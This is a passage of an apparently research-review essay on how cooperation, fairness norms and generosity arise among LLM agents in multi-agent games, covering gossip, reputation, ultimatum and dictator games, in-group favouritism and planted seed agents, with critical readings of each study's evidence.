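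Gossip is useful only if agents can interpret it and partly check it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents what the digits meant. Even then, several models gave less than they did with full messages. In another test, two attackers always refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept refusing.

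Gossip matters far less when agents can meet again and choose their partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents start out prosocial and others self-interested. After each encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and of its own standing, each with a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep a link to that partner, and may gossip about it to others. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a trustee could share as promised or keep. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds:

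| What agents have | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered the result by 2 to 4 percentage points, while removing reputation lowered it by 47 to 72. Agents that can remember a partner and drop it have less need for other agents' reports. In Zhu and colleagues' game, by contrast, each partner is a stranger and the reports are the only evidence about it. RepuNet's gossip also gave agents little warning, since about 90% of it in the energy-saving scenario was positive.

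The comparison can't show which part of the reputation module causes agents to cooperate. They may cooperate because defectors lose their partners, and cooperators did cluster together in the networks while defectors became isolated. But the module also makes each agent write down how others probably see it. That reminder alone might make an agent cooperate more, even if nobody used the scores.

### How language models judge donors

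Image scoring and the standing rule rate a donor differently when it refuses to help someone with a bad reputation, so the donor's own reputation then depends on which rule a language model applies.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to rate donors as good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios. Each scenario says whether the recipient already had a good or bad reputation and whether the donor helped. Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. The models disagreed about bad recipients, for whom theorists distinguish four main rules:

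| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation in the mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one near stern judging. Many models' verdicts also varied with the donor's and recipient's apparent gender or cultural background, or with the kind of help involved.

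The cooperation figures come from equations, not from LLM agents playing the game. Pires and colleagues model 100 people who imitate successful strategies and adopt a language model's verdicts as their own. Each gift is worth five times as much to the recipient as it costs the giver. The figures in the table are for the case where everyone shares the same opinion of each person. If people hold private opinions instead, the ranking changes, and Llama 3.3 70B's rule goes from producing the most cooperation to producing almost none.

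Stern judging breaks down when agents disagree about reputations. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Ben thinks Carl is bad, and a donor refuses to help Carl. Ann now considers the donor bad and Ben considers the donor good, so one disagreement has produced another. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores Carl's reputation, and it sustains a moderate amount of cooperation whether or not agents share opinions.

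Instructing a model to promote cooperation can therefore backfire. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. Image scoring is a good choice if opinions are private, but with a shared record the equations favour simple standing or stern judging. A designer who wants agents to judge one another would have to choose a rule that suits how reputations circulate.

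### Giving that ignores the stakes

Some agents give more when reputation rewards it, but others give about the same amount in situations that call for very different behaviour. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose their savings with probability *p*.

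If every agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does best on average by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half and by contributing exactly the target amount when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0, contributing only reduces an agent's payoff. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

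Huynh and colleagues filled each game with six copies of one model. The usual prompt didn't give the agents a goal, but another version told them that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average total that an agent contributed:

| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff as goal, no risk | Own payoff as goal, 10% risk | Own payoff as goal, 90% risk |
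|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, every model except Grok gave almost the same amount at every positive risk, a pattern Huynh and colleagues call a default. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split didn't lower any model's contribution. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, which caution can't explain, though strong caution could explain contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything. The agents didn't simply misunderstand the odds either. When asked separately which strategy earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each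 risk level they were asked about, but then kept contributing the same amount.

The agents responded more to other players than to risk. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents with five scripted partners that always gave 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. Claude agents gave about 8 units when their partners gave nothing and 15 when their partners were the most generous. The best choice in both cases was to give nothing, because the partners' behaviour had already decided the outcome. Qwen and Grok agents kept contributing even after the record showed that the target was safe or out of reach. The prompt didn't display the running total, so faulty addition may account for some of these wasted contributions.

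A fixed share also leaves a group no margin for error. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of them almost always missed the target by one round's contributions. Groups of Gemini agents always reached it, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

Defaults make it harder to show that a norm has spread. When six copies of Gemini all contribute 2 in round after round, each would probably have done so without any influence from the others, even though the pattern looks like a well-established fairness norm. Similarly, in *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 70B agents with explicit reasoning turned off cooperated at least 99.5% of the time in a public-goods game, whether they saw the last 80 rounds or none. An agent that sees no past rounds can't have learned generosity from the others.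 The same model gave the most in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, so the rewards may have had little effect on its high contributions there.

To show that generosity spreads, researchers need groups whose members start out giving different amounts. If it spreads, those amounts should converge when the agents can see one another's contributions and stay apart when they can't. The gossip and RepuNet experiments provide part of this evidence, since the same model gives much less when it loses information about others. But they show only that agents give more under observation, not that one agent's generosity makes another more generous.

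### A shared stock and a norm the group votes on

A familiar game may also prompt a model to repeat what it has read about such games. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to avoid this by not telling agents how their actions lead to payoffs. The agents fish from a shared stock and must eat a fixed amount each round. They see the size of the stock, their own recent results and those of a few others, but have to work out how much fishing the stock can sustain.

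Agents can punish one another at a loss to themselves, learn from those that are doing well, and vote on a group norm. For the vote, each agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, everyone chooses among the proposals, and all agents read the winning rule before the next round. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

The right amount of restraint depends on how fast the stock recovers. If *R* is what remains after fishing and *K* is the most that the water can hold, the stock grows by

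*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*).

The stock grows fastest at half capacity, where growth equals *rK*/4. Agents can therefore take at most 5% of capacity each round in the harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) and 15% in the rich one (*r* = 0.6) without shrinking the stock.

Gupta and colleagues first simulated simple agents that follow numerical rules. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups, which fished less, lasted longest because selfish groups used up the stock. In the rich environment, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, some of which starved even though there were plenty of fish to catch.

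The reversal was only partial among LLM agents, which began with mottos such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh environment, altruistic groups lasted longer on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), but groups on smaller models collapsed early with either kind of motto. In the rich environment, groups on smaller models often lasted longer with selfish mottos. GPT-4o and Claude groups usually ended after about 30 rounds with either kind, while DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit. The share of altruistic agents explained only about 2% of the variation in survival in each environment, while the choice of model explained 28% in the rich one.

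DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success is further evidence against a general link between reasoning and overuse. Its groups adjusted their rules as they learned and cautiously raised their fishing targets late in the game, while GPT-4o groups kept almost the same target throughout. A norm of restraint can spread through a whole group and still do harm if nobody revises it when food is plentiful.

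Gupta and colleagues also tested three models without the vote, without learning from successful agents, and without either. Groups with only the vote lasted 27 rounds on average, groups with only the learning lasted 18, and groups with neither lasted 16. The vote alone helped GPT-4o groups much less, and they lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models. Learning from successful agents can mislead, because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs out. Groups with selfish mottos sometimes lasted longer with the vote alone than with both.

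### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Free-riders earning more than contributors | Four tokens lost for each one spent | Agents leave for a group without it, or punish so much that they lose the gains from contributing |
| Rewards | Contributors falling behind free-riders | Nothing to the group as a whole, but a token to each giver | Agents collect rewards and give none |
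| Gossip | Defectors finding partners who don't know their record | A message after each encounter | The game has a known end, or agents can't interpret the messages |
| Reputation with a choice of partners | The same agent exploiting others repeatedly | An assessment after each encounter | Agents can't recognise one another, or their opinions diverge |
| A norm chosen by vote | Overuse when agents have no common limit | Two model calls per agent per round | The group picks a poor limit or keeps it too long |

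Gossip and reputation had the largest measured effects and use few resources, but they depend on stable identities, because a defector that can return under a new name loses its bad record. Punishment still works in that case, because agents punish a free-rider in the same round, before it can change its name. However, somebody has to give up resources to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds elected managers to a public-goods game with punishment, and Vallinder and Hughes tested costly punishment over several generations of their donor game.

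Letting the same agents meet again may also support cooperation, since they can then repay one another directly. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms of this kind across four social dilemmas. Huynh and colleagues report that it found cooperation sustained by repetition weakens when the players differ. This is a serious limitation for agents that work for different owners, because most of the experiments above filled each group with copies of a single model.

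## Experiments on dividing money: ultimatum, dictator and allocation games

Games about dividing money make it easier to distinguish between defaults that agents start with and norms they learn from one another. A researcher can ask an agent for a split before it has met any other agents, let it watch others, and then ask again. The first split must come from the agent's training or prompt, and only the change between the two splits can come from other agents.

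### What agents give before they meet anyone

In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse the split, so a self-interested agent would keep everything. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested how eight models divided $10 with another participant, running each of ten neutral versions of the instructions ten times. Most models usually gave half, whereas people give about 28% on average. When the models didn't split the money equally, most of them gave more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of it. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and favoured itself more often than the others did.

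These amounts depend heavily on the wording of the prompts, including the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. Several models became more generous when the researchers replaced a one-line system prompt with the long one from DeepSeek's chatbot, while Claude's system prompt had little effect. Gemini gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller share. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half throughout.

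In a population experiment, a rise in giving could come from the text that describes the other agents rather than from anything those agents did. Changing the wording of a prompt, such as writing "BTC" for "Bitcoin", gives an agent no reason to be more generous. A good test therefore keeps the format of the text fixed and changes only the behaviour it reports.

Some models will also pay to punish an unfair split that doesn't affect them. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented agents with 60 cases in which one player divides $30 with another. The agent can accept the division and collect $10, or spend part of that $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal divisions at a high rate whatever the price. The GPT models rarely punished fair divisions and punished very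 unfair ones more often than people did, while Qwen 2.5 7B seldom punished at all. Populations running on different models would therefore punish low offers at very different rates, even before any agent has learned from another.

A prompt can tell agents how much to value fairness, but it doesn't fully determine how they divide the money. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games between pairs of agents told to be greedy, fair or selfless. The proposer could make another offer after a refusal, for up to five rounds, so refusing was less risky than in the standard game. Two fair agents always reached a deal, almost always in the first round.

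Agents told to be greedy or selfless nearly always chose strategies that matched their instructions, but their splits were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues had expected. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences moderates extreme behaviour. Their expectations, such as a greedy proposer claiming at least 70%, were rough estimates, so the size of the gap means little. But the same tendency in both kinds of agent suggests that the models already favour equal splits and that instructions only partly override this preference.

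### Ultimatum offers between fixed pairs

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation system called Light Society. Its ultimatum experiment is far smaller than the title suggests. In a single round, proposers offered an average of 41.0 out of 100, about what people offer, and responders refused low offers much more often than high ones. Each agent plays a person drawn from an international survey, with details such as age, job and religion, so its offers may partly reflect training data about how people play this game.

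The researchers then had 300 pairs play ten rounds each. The mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. Responders' refusal rate rose to 19.0% in round 7, then fell to about 2% by the end. At that rate, a proposer offering 27 earns about 72 points on average, while one offering 40 earns at most 60.

Experience therefore made the splits less equal. Mandal and colleagues' equations likewise favour low offers in long games when receivers give in. But responders near the end of a game have less to gain from refusing, since few better offers can follow, so the late drop in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that they had come to see 27 as fair.

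Repetition had the opposite effect in Light Society's trust game, in which one agent sends another up to $10, the program triples the amount, and the recipient decides how much to return. Over seven rounds with the same partner, agents sent and returned more. Each dollar sent creates two extra dollars, so both agents can gain from greater trust. In the ultimatum game the total is fixed, so once a responder accepts, one agent can get more only if the other gets less.

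The ultimatum runs don't test whether a norm spreads, because each proposer meets the same responder ten times and nothing that happens in one pair can affect the other 299. The falling average combines 300 separate adjustments. To observe spread, researchers would have to keep changing the pairs, so that a responder used to offers of 40 brings that expectation to a new proposer. They would also have to add new agents and see whether those agents adopt the usual offer.

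Hardly any studies follow ultimatum offers through a large, changing population of LLM agents in this way. Yadav and colleagues also used isolated pairs, and Song and colleagues used a mathematical model of simple imitators. In *Learning to Be Fair*, agents with different moral commitments negotiate over resources and revise their ideas of fairness in response to one another, but in two allocation scenarios rather than the ultimatum game. Nobody has yet shown whether a standard offer can become established among LLM agents and persist as new agents join.

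### Learning from what a group does

The best evidence that agents learn from one another how to divide things comes from an allocation game. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. Most societies had eight agents in two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It kept a log of what it gave and received, with everyone's group marked. Afterwards, it made a series of test decisions, each with no memory of the others.

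In the free version of the test, the agent must divide all ten points between the two candidates. In the costly version, it can also keep points for itself. Chen measures favouritism as the points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the points given to the other candidate.

In the free version, GPT-4.1 mini agents with no history favoured their own group by about 6 points because of the group name alone, and ten rounds of history added almost nothing. In the costly version, the effect of the name fell to about 2 points and history added nearly 4. The reversal was larger for GPT-5.6 Terra, where the effect of the name fell from 9.6 points to 2.3 and the effect of history rose from 0.4 to 7.8. Chen attributes the small effect of history in the free version to a ceiling, since agents already gave most of the points to their own group because of the name alone.

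History also made agents more generous. In the costly version, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a history, agents on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models kept between 0 and 2.8 points, less than the 3.3 they would keep in an equal three-way split. But generosity did not make them fair, as GPT-5.6 Terra agents gave away practically everything, nearly all of it to their own side.

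### Histories written by the researcher

In a live game, agents produce the behaviour that they later seem to copy, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Chen therefore also wrote histories by hand and gave them to agents in place of the ten live rounds. The table shows favouritism in the costly version under four of these histories, with negative numbers meaning that the agent favoured the other group:

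| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits equally | Own group favours the other group | Groups favour themselves, but the own-group candidate was stingy and the outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
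| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

In all eighteen models, favouritism fell to 1.6 points or less after a history of equal treatment, and it reversed after a history in which the agent's own group had favoured the other group.

This is strong evidence of learning from observed behaviour, because only the recorded moves change while the model, the task and the number of rounds stay the same. The reversal is especially informative because a built-in preference for one's own group couldn't produce it. Repeating training text about people in such experiments couldn't produce it either, since people are known for favouring their own side.

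Repayment could explain part of the effect. An agent whose own group favours outsiders has also received less from that group, and may be giving to those who gave to it. The last column shows that personal treatment matters a great deal to the stronger models, which sided with a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. But in the live games, agents also extended their favouritism to newcomers who had never given them anything and whom they knew only by group name. The effect of history grew with the number of rounds, although some models reached their maximum after only two.

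The evidence on how much agents give is weaker than the evidence on whom they favour. No scripted history shows a group whose members keep their points, so it is unclear whether agents became generous because they copied generosity, returned it, or just read about ten rounds in which points changed hands.

### Models that always split equally

Three models split the points equally between the groups in live games, whatever the names or history. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. But Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by more than 5 points when they read scripted histories of groups that favoured themselves, which suggests that these two models were not following a firm principle of fairness.

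Astra's agents stayed fair because they opened every game with an equal split and so never saw any other split to copy. When the history showed only the agent's own past moves, Astra showed almost no favouritism (0.2 points), but when it showed only other agents' moves, favouritism rose to 5.0 points. Astra therefore splits equally by default but stops doing so when others behave differently.

Opus 5.5 was less likely to copy favouritism. It hardly favoured its own group even when every group in the log favoured its own members, but it did copy a group that was generous to outsiders. It seems to start out reluctant to favour its own side rather than committed to equal shares.

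### Betrayal, reprimands and single acts of generosity

A history of bad treatment can make agents less generous. In another of Chen's experiments, two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest of the group goes along. Agents on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models then kept 8 or 9 of their ten points, even when the candidate from their own group had taken no part.

Chen then compared ways to repair the damage. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra agents favoured their group by 2.3 points if nobody had responded to it, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand gave the victim no points, but it showed what the group expected of its members. Disapproval seems able to support a norm without changing anyone's payoff, unlike the punishments in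 public-goods games.

A single generous act had much less influence. When a member of the group won a prize and shared it, agents treated the winner differently, but the other members received almost exactly what they would have otherwise, except on the two smallest models. Chen had predicted a wider effect, and concludes that agents learn a norm from repeated behaviour. One conspicuous gift is therefore unlikely to start a norm of giving among such agents.

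These effects also depend on the prompt, at least in weaker models. Rewriting the task in plain prose cut the effect of live history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to −0.1. On nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried.

*NormGym* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Chen's. Its agents had to work out an unstated norm from the sanctions that followed violations. Their descriptions of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the learning happened early, although the sanctions continued.

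Chen scores how agents divide points, while *NormGym* scores whether an agent can state the rule. An agent could copy an equal split without being able to say when the rule applies or what would violate it. Agents may be able to imitate a norm just by watching others comply, but they seem to need to see what the group punishes to learn its limits.

### Unfair treatment in a network

Agents that copy their neighbours' generosity may also become less generous when their neighbours do. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 104 GPT-4o agents on a network in which each had about six neighbours. Agents rated their willingness to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle on a seven-point scale. A random fifth of the agents faced an unequal burden for the same tasks. In each of 30 rounds, a tenth of the connections became active, and the agents they linked saw each other's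 latest answers.

By round 10, most agents reported that the situation was unfair, whether or not they had been in the affected fifth. Willingness to help also declined throughout the network. In separate before-and-after tests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, unequal burdens lowered willingness by 19–23%, and unequal rewards or recognition lowered it by 25–32%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline in the network to a spreading sense of unfairness, since agents that reported more unfairness were less willing to help. But agents could have lowered their answers simply because their neighbours had, and asking them about unfairness in every round may have drawn their attention to it. The agents also gave nothing up when they rated their willingness on the seven-point scale. Chen's free and costly versions gave opposite impressions of the same models, so a drop in these ratings is weak evidence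 that agents would actually give less.

### Equal splits that waste resources

An equal split can be a bad one. Suppose two agents share 6 units of wood and 6 of stone, and one needs all the wood for its project while the other needs all the stone. If each takes 3 units of each resource, neither can finish. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) built a negotiation game around this kind of problem in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents with private projects exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing.

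Agents ordered equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of 2,880 rounds, and about half of those rounds (6.1% of the total) fell short of the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness", a shortcut that spares agents the work of finding out what the other needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used equal splits most often and GPT-5 mini least. In some scenarios, both agents could have completed their best plans, so any shortfall left at least one worse off and neither better off. In others, the best total required one agent to concede something.

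The evidence that equal splits caused the losses is weak. According to Yao and colleagues' results for each pair of models, rounds with equal splits fell short of the best outcome about as often as rounds overall (49% versus about 48%).

Lack of information does seem to encourage wasteful equal splits. When Yao and colleagues showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before they talked, these splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. But the pair found the best joint outcome no more often, in 50.0% of rounds compared with 52.9% before. They now tended to settle on an early plan and keep it even when a better one was available.

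## Experiments that plant a minority or mix models

Researchers can test whether one agent's giving influences another's by placing a few agents with a known behaviour among ordinary ones and watching how the ordinary ones respond. Committed minorities placed this way overturned conventions in naming games, but there the agents that switched earned more once enough others had switched too. In most of the experiments below, agents that become more generous give something up.

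Planted agents also change a group's results simply by being counted in them. If two planted agents out of ten always give everything and the other eight give 40%, the average is 52%, even though the eight have not changed their behavior. The useful measure is how the ordinary agents' choices differ with and without planted agents in the group.

### Programs that always contribute

Hu and colleagues ran 108 sessions of their ten-agent public-goods game on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with zero, one or two programs that always contribute everything. They also varied whether agents knew the game would last ten rounds and what they saw of one another's contributions. The results cover only the LLM agents.

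Without planted givers, contributions started at about 55% of wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. With one planted giver they fell by only 0.2 points per round, and with two they rose by 1.2 points. Letting agents see everyone's contributions helped about as much as one planted giver. The statistical model uses DeepSeek-V3 as its reference, so these slopes describe DeepSeek groups most directly. Its coefficients imply that Gemini agents gave slightly more each round even without planted givers.

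The agents followed the planted givers only partway. With two programs planted as givers and everyone else giving 55%, an agent that matched the other nine's average from the previous round would rise to 65% in one round. The programs actually improved the trend by 4.3 points per round.

### What planted givers do to the measurements

Hu and colleagues used their three-part split of contributions to look for changes in the agents' attitudes. With two planted givers, the agents' error in predicting what the others gave shifted down by 5.0 points, and the gap between their predictions and their own gifts shifted down by 4.1. The researchers conclude that the agents became pessimistic about the group and took advantage of the planted givers, so the better surroundings hid a decline in willingness to give.

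Most of this follows from the definitions. "The others" include the programs, which always give 100%. With *k* programs in a group of ten, and LLM agents that give a share *c* on average, the other nine members give

(*k* + (9 − *k*)*c*) / 9

from the average LLM agent's point of view. That is more than the agent's own *c* by *k*(1 − *c*)/9. The prediction error and the gap together have to cancel this excess, so on average they must add up to

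−*k*(1 − *c*) / 9.

Without programs the sum is zero. With two programs and agents that give 59%, it is −9.1 points, exactly the sum of the two changes Hu and colleagues report. An average of 59% is about what we'd expect from agents that start near 55% and slowly rise. The sum would therefore look the same if no agent had become more cynical or more selfish.

Arithmetic doesn't determine how the total divides between the two parts, so the agents may really have underestimated their groups. But the gap between prediction and gift can widen without any change in attitude. An agent that always gives nine-tenths of what it expects from others will give 45% when it expects 50%, and 63% when it expects 70%, so its gap grows from 5 points to 7. To detect whether agents became less willing to give, researchers would have to compare agents that made the same prediction in groups with and without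 planted givers.

Hu and colleagues also found that agents' reasoning contained slightly fewer words about risk in groups with planted givers (0.80 per 100 characters, compared with 0.83 without them). They interpreted this as agents leaving the worry about risk to the programs. With nearly a thousand agents, a difference that small can be statistically significant, but it seems unlikely to explain much.

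### One trained agent in a team of five

The planted givers in that game can only set an example, but *You Only Align Once* tests an agent that argues. Two teams of five play the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the members of a team speak in turn, then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate or defect. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, these points are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10.

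The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation. They kept only those that defended cooperation on principle, even after the other team had exploited the speaker's team, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on them. They then placed the fine-tuned model among four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B, in versions of the game not used in training. The share of rounds in which the team cooperated rose from 24.8% to 62.2%.

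Part of this rise would occur without persuasion, because the seed also votes. If members voted independently, one fixed vote for cooperation would lift the rate from 24.8% to about 45%. Consistent with this, a control seed fine-tuned on general reasoning problems, with nothing about cooperation, raised the rate to 41%, though adding more such seeds lowered it to about 30%.

The researchers measured the effect of the seed's arguments by muting it, so that it could only announce its vote. Cooperation was then 38%, which suggests that the arguments add about 24 points. But three seeds are a majority in a team of five, so the team would always cooperate if they all voted to, and muted teams with three or four seeds cooperated in only 50% of rounds. Muting must therefore have changed how the seeds voted, so the 24-point difference is probably larger than the arguments' effect on the other agents.

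Larger teams provide better evidence for persuasion. In teams of fifteen, one seed raised cooperation from 52% to 100% in a version about a trade war and from 60% to 98% in one about sharing computer chips. The seed's own vote could account for a rise of only about 10 points. The effect is probably larger because everyone hears each speech, and members who adopt the argument repeat it to those who speak later. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation only from 32% to 36% in the trade war version, but from 38% to 80% in the chip version.

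Adding one seed also raised cooperation in teams of other models, from about 65% to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 41% to 66% for Mistral Small 3.1. One seed trained on arguments for defection had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

It is less clear that a norm of generosity is spreading here. Team members share a single payoff, so an agent that starts cooperating doesn't fall behind teammates who still want to defect. According to the paper's appendix, the opposing team in the main experiments always defects. Against that opponent, a team loses 6 points in an ordinary round by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the seed would be persuading its team to accept a larger loss. (The mute test must have used a different opponent, because the payoffs reported for it could not arise against permanent defectors.) An agent that can persuade a team to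 do this could harm an owner whose agents face hostile ones.

The researchers also ran a public-goods game in which each agent sets its own contribution, which is closer to the case where givers lose out individually. The unmodified agents' contributions rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. These figures exclude the seeds' own contributions, so the increase shows that the seeds influenced the other agents, though much less than in the team vote.

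### The trading world

The same researchers moved their agents to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents live on a grid and use up sugar and spice at every time step. Half need mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so agents that don't trade tend to starve. When two agents meet, they talk and negotiate a swap, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised.

In this world, a population of 100 trained agents had a trade success rate of 91.5%, compared with 21.6% for a population of 100 unmodified agents. Both populations had prompts telling them to exploit others, but the trained agents mostly traded honestly anyway. This shows that the training carries over to a new game and can override a prompt. It doesn't show whether honest trading spreads, because the two populations were separate.

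To test for spread, the researchers mixed trained altruists with unmodified agents that had neutral prompts. The important column is the one for trades in which neither side is a seed:

| Seeds | Seed with unmodified agent | Two unmodified agents, whole run | Two unmodified agents, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
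| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

The paper puts the threshold for spread at 50% seeds, based on the late steps of the run, when trade between unmodified agents succeeded three times as often as it did without seeds. Over the whole run, this trade succeeded only 3.4 percentage points more often with 50% seeds than with none, and it did worse with 40%.

The late figures include only agents that are still alive. Without seeds, three-quarters of the agents starve, and from step 60 onwards others die of old age. When half the population is seeded, the survivors have had many honest partners. They may include mistrustful agents who would have starved in a harsher world, or good traders who would have survived anywhere. Comparisons of the late rates therefore mix the seeds' influence with differences in who survived. The researchers also tried no share above 50%, so the results can't distinguish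 a threshold from a noisy upward trend.

Unmodified agents benefit from seeds without learning from them. With half the population trained, an unmodified agent meets a seed in about half its encounters, and its overall success rate rises to roughly 57%. Agents that complete more trades also tend to value cooperation more. In a population of 100 neutral agents, those with five trades or fewer ended up valuing cooperation one point less on a five-point scale, while those with more than twenty valued it 0.75 points more. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which early rejections make agents pessimistic. Starvation also complicates the link between trades and attitudes, because an agent that dies early makes few trades whatever it believes.

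They attribute the contrast with the Red-Black Game to communication. A speech to a team reaches everyone at once, whereas a trader can influence only one partner at a time, and bad experiences accumulate in between. This explanation is plausible, but the trading world also has different payoffs and a different length, and it lets agents cheat one another individually.

### Cooperators and defectors in pairwise games

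In the experiment of Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, planted agents have to make their case through moves alone. Five agents running on the same model play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for exactly ten rounds, without knowing who their partner is. Two of the five have a prompt telling them to stay cooperative and not to retaliate. The outcome is how much more often the other three cooperate than they do in a group without such partners:

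| Model | Change in cooperation among ordinary agents |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +12 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +1 point |
| Gemma 3 12B | −9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 points |

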